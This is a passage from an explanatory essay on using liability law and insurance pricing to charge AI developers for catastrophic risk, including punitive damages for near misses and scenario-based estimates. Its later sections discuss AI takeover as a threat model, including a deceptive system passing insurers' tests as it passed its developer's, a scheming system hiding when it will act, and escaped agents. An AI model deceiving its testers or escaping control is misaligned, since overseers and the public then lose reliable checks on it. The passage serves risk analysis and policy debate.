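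It is still possible to make developers pay in advance for the danger they create. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and one of its co-authors, to expand *punitive damages*, which courts add to the compensation that victims receive. After a near miss, a court would charge the developer for the catastrophe that could have happened. The simplest formula for the extra damages is:

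Extra damages = expected uninsurable loss ÷ chance of a near miss

Suppose a developer's decision creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same decision has a 10% chance of leading to a near miss, extra damages of $10 billion for the near miss would make the developer bear the full expected loss. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay.

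Weil's approach therefore depends on medium-sized failures that resemble a catastrophe, cause harm that victims can sue over, and happen often enough to keep the damages affordable. If a dangerous system takes over without warning, there will be no near miss to sue over.

Punitive damages also conflict with insurance. Developers might need insurance to pay them, but insurers find liability easier to cover when courts limit or prohibit them. Limiting punitive damages would encourage more cover for medium-sized disasters, but it would remove the charge on developers for the risk of uninsurable ones. Legal scholars disagree about which effect matters more.

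### Prices based on imagined disasters

If insurers can't estimate the risk from past claims, they could try to estimate it from scenarios. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In one survey, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and radioactive material, and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues propose regularly doing the same for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and spreading it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost.

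Writing stories about possible harms separately from estimating their probabilities is meant to stop a vivid story from automatically getting a high probability. This method could fill in the middle of the distribution, where there are almost no records of harm from AI, but the result would depend on which stories people chose to write. A team that wrote only about minor accidents and human extinction would produce a bimodal distribution whatever the true shape.

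The model borrowed from insurance is a *compound Poisson process*, in which disasters arrive at random at a constant average rate. It assumes that the average loss is finite and that the distribution of losses has a *moment-generating function*, a formula from which its mean, variance and higher moments can be derived. No uncapped power law has such a function, and those with the heaviest tails also have an infinite mean. Capping the losses satisfies both assumptions, but the estimate is then sensitive to where the cap is set.

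The model also treats disasters as independent, which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. One newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks, and damage to power grids could spread to transport and financial markets. The researchers also warn against assigning an infinite loss to a single imagined event, such as the end of the world, because that loss would outweigh every benefit of AI however unlikely the event was.

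### Can small claims teach insurers about takeover?

The takeover argument gives a reason to doubt all of these proposals, because a dangerous system could be waiting to act even when there are few incidents or insurance claims. An insurer could see claims fall for ten years, cut its premiums and give people a false sense of safety.

Trout replies that when a single loss could ruin insurers, they study how it might happen instead of relying on past claims, as nuclear insurers did when they had few accidents to learn from. He thinks insurers handle dangers they have recognised much better than those they have overlooked. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid, while many business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Takeover is at least a danger people have already described.

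But AI is harder to study than a reactor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends testing AI agents directly before insuring them, but a deceptive system might pass an insurer's tests just as it passed its developer's. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study the law and policy of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will be able to price even the ordinary risks of a particular AI company. Trout concedes that this will be difficult and expects premiums to depend on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations, which would at least discourage companies from deploying AI too widely.

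Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a constant rate of disasters may be a good model of a scheming system, because such a system would avoid signalling when it would act. On this assumption, an insurer should not lower its premium after a quiet year. But the assumption doesn't determine what the rate is. They also point out that a misaligned system might choose the attacks that nobody had imagined, so some scenarios might have to stay secret.

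Some precautions work whether or not an AI system is honest. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, and AI insurers could similarly insist on secure test environments and strict limits on what an agent may do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a rule against letting any one agent combine access to untrusted information, access to private data and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An insurer that would have to pay for damage caused by an escaped agent has a reason to require such measures, even if it thinks a takeover is impossible.

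How much insurers' requirements would reduce the risk of takeover depends on how often a takeover would begin with the kind of failure that insurers pay for. Suppose the requirements prevent half of these failures. The risk of takeover then falls by 40% if 80% of it comes through such failures, but by only 5% if 10% does. Insurers' claims records would look equally good in both cases.
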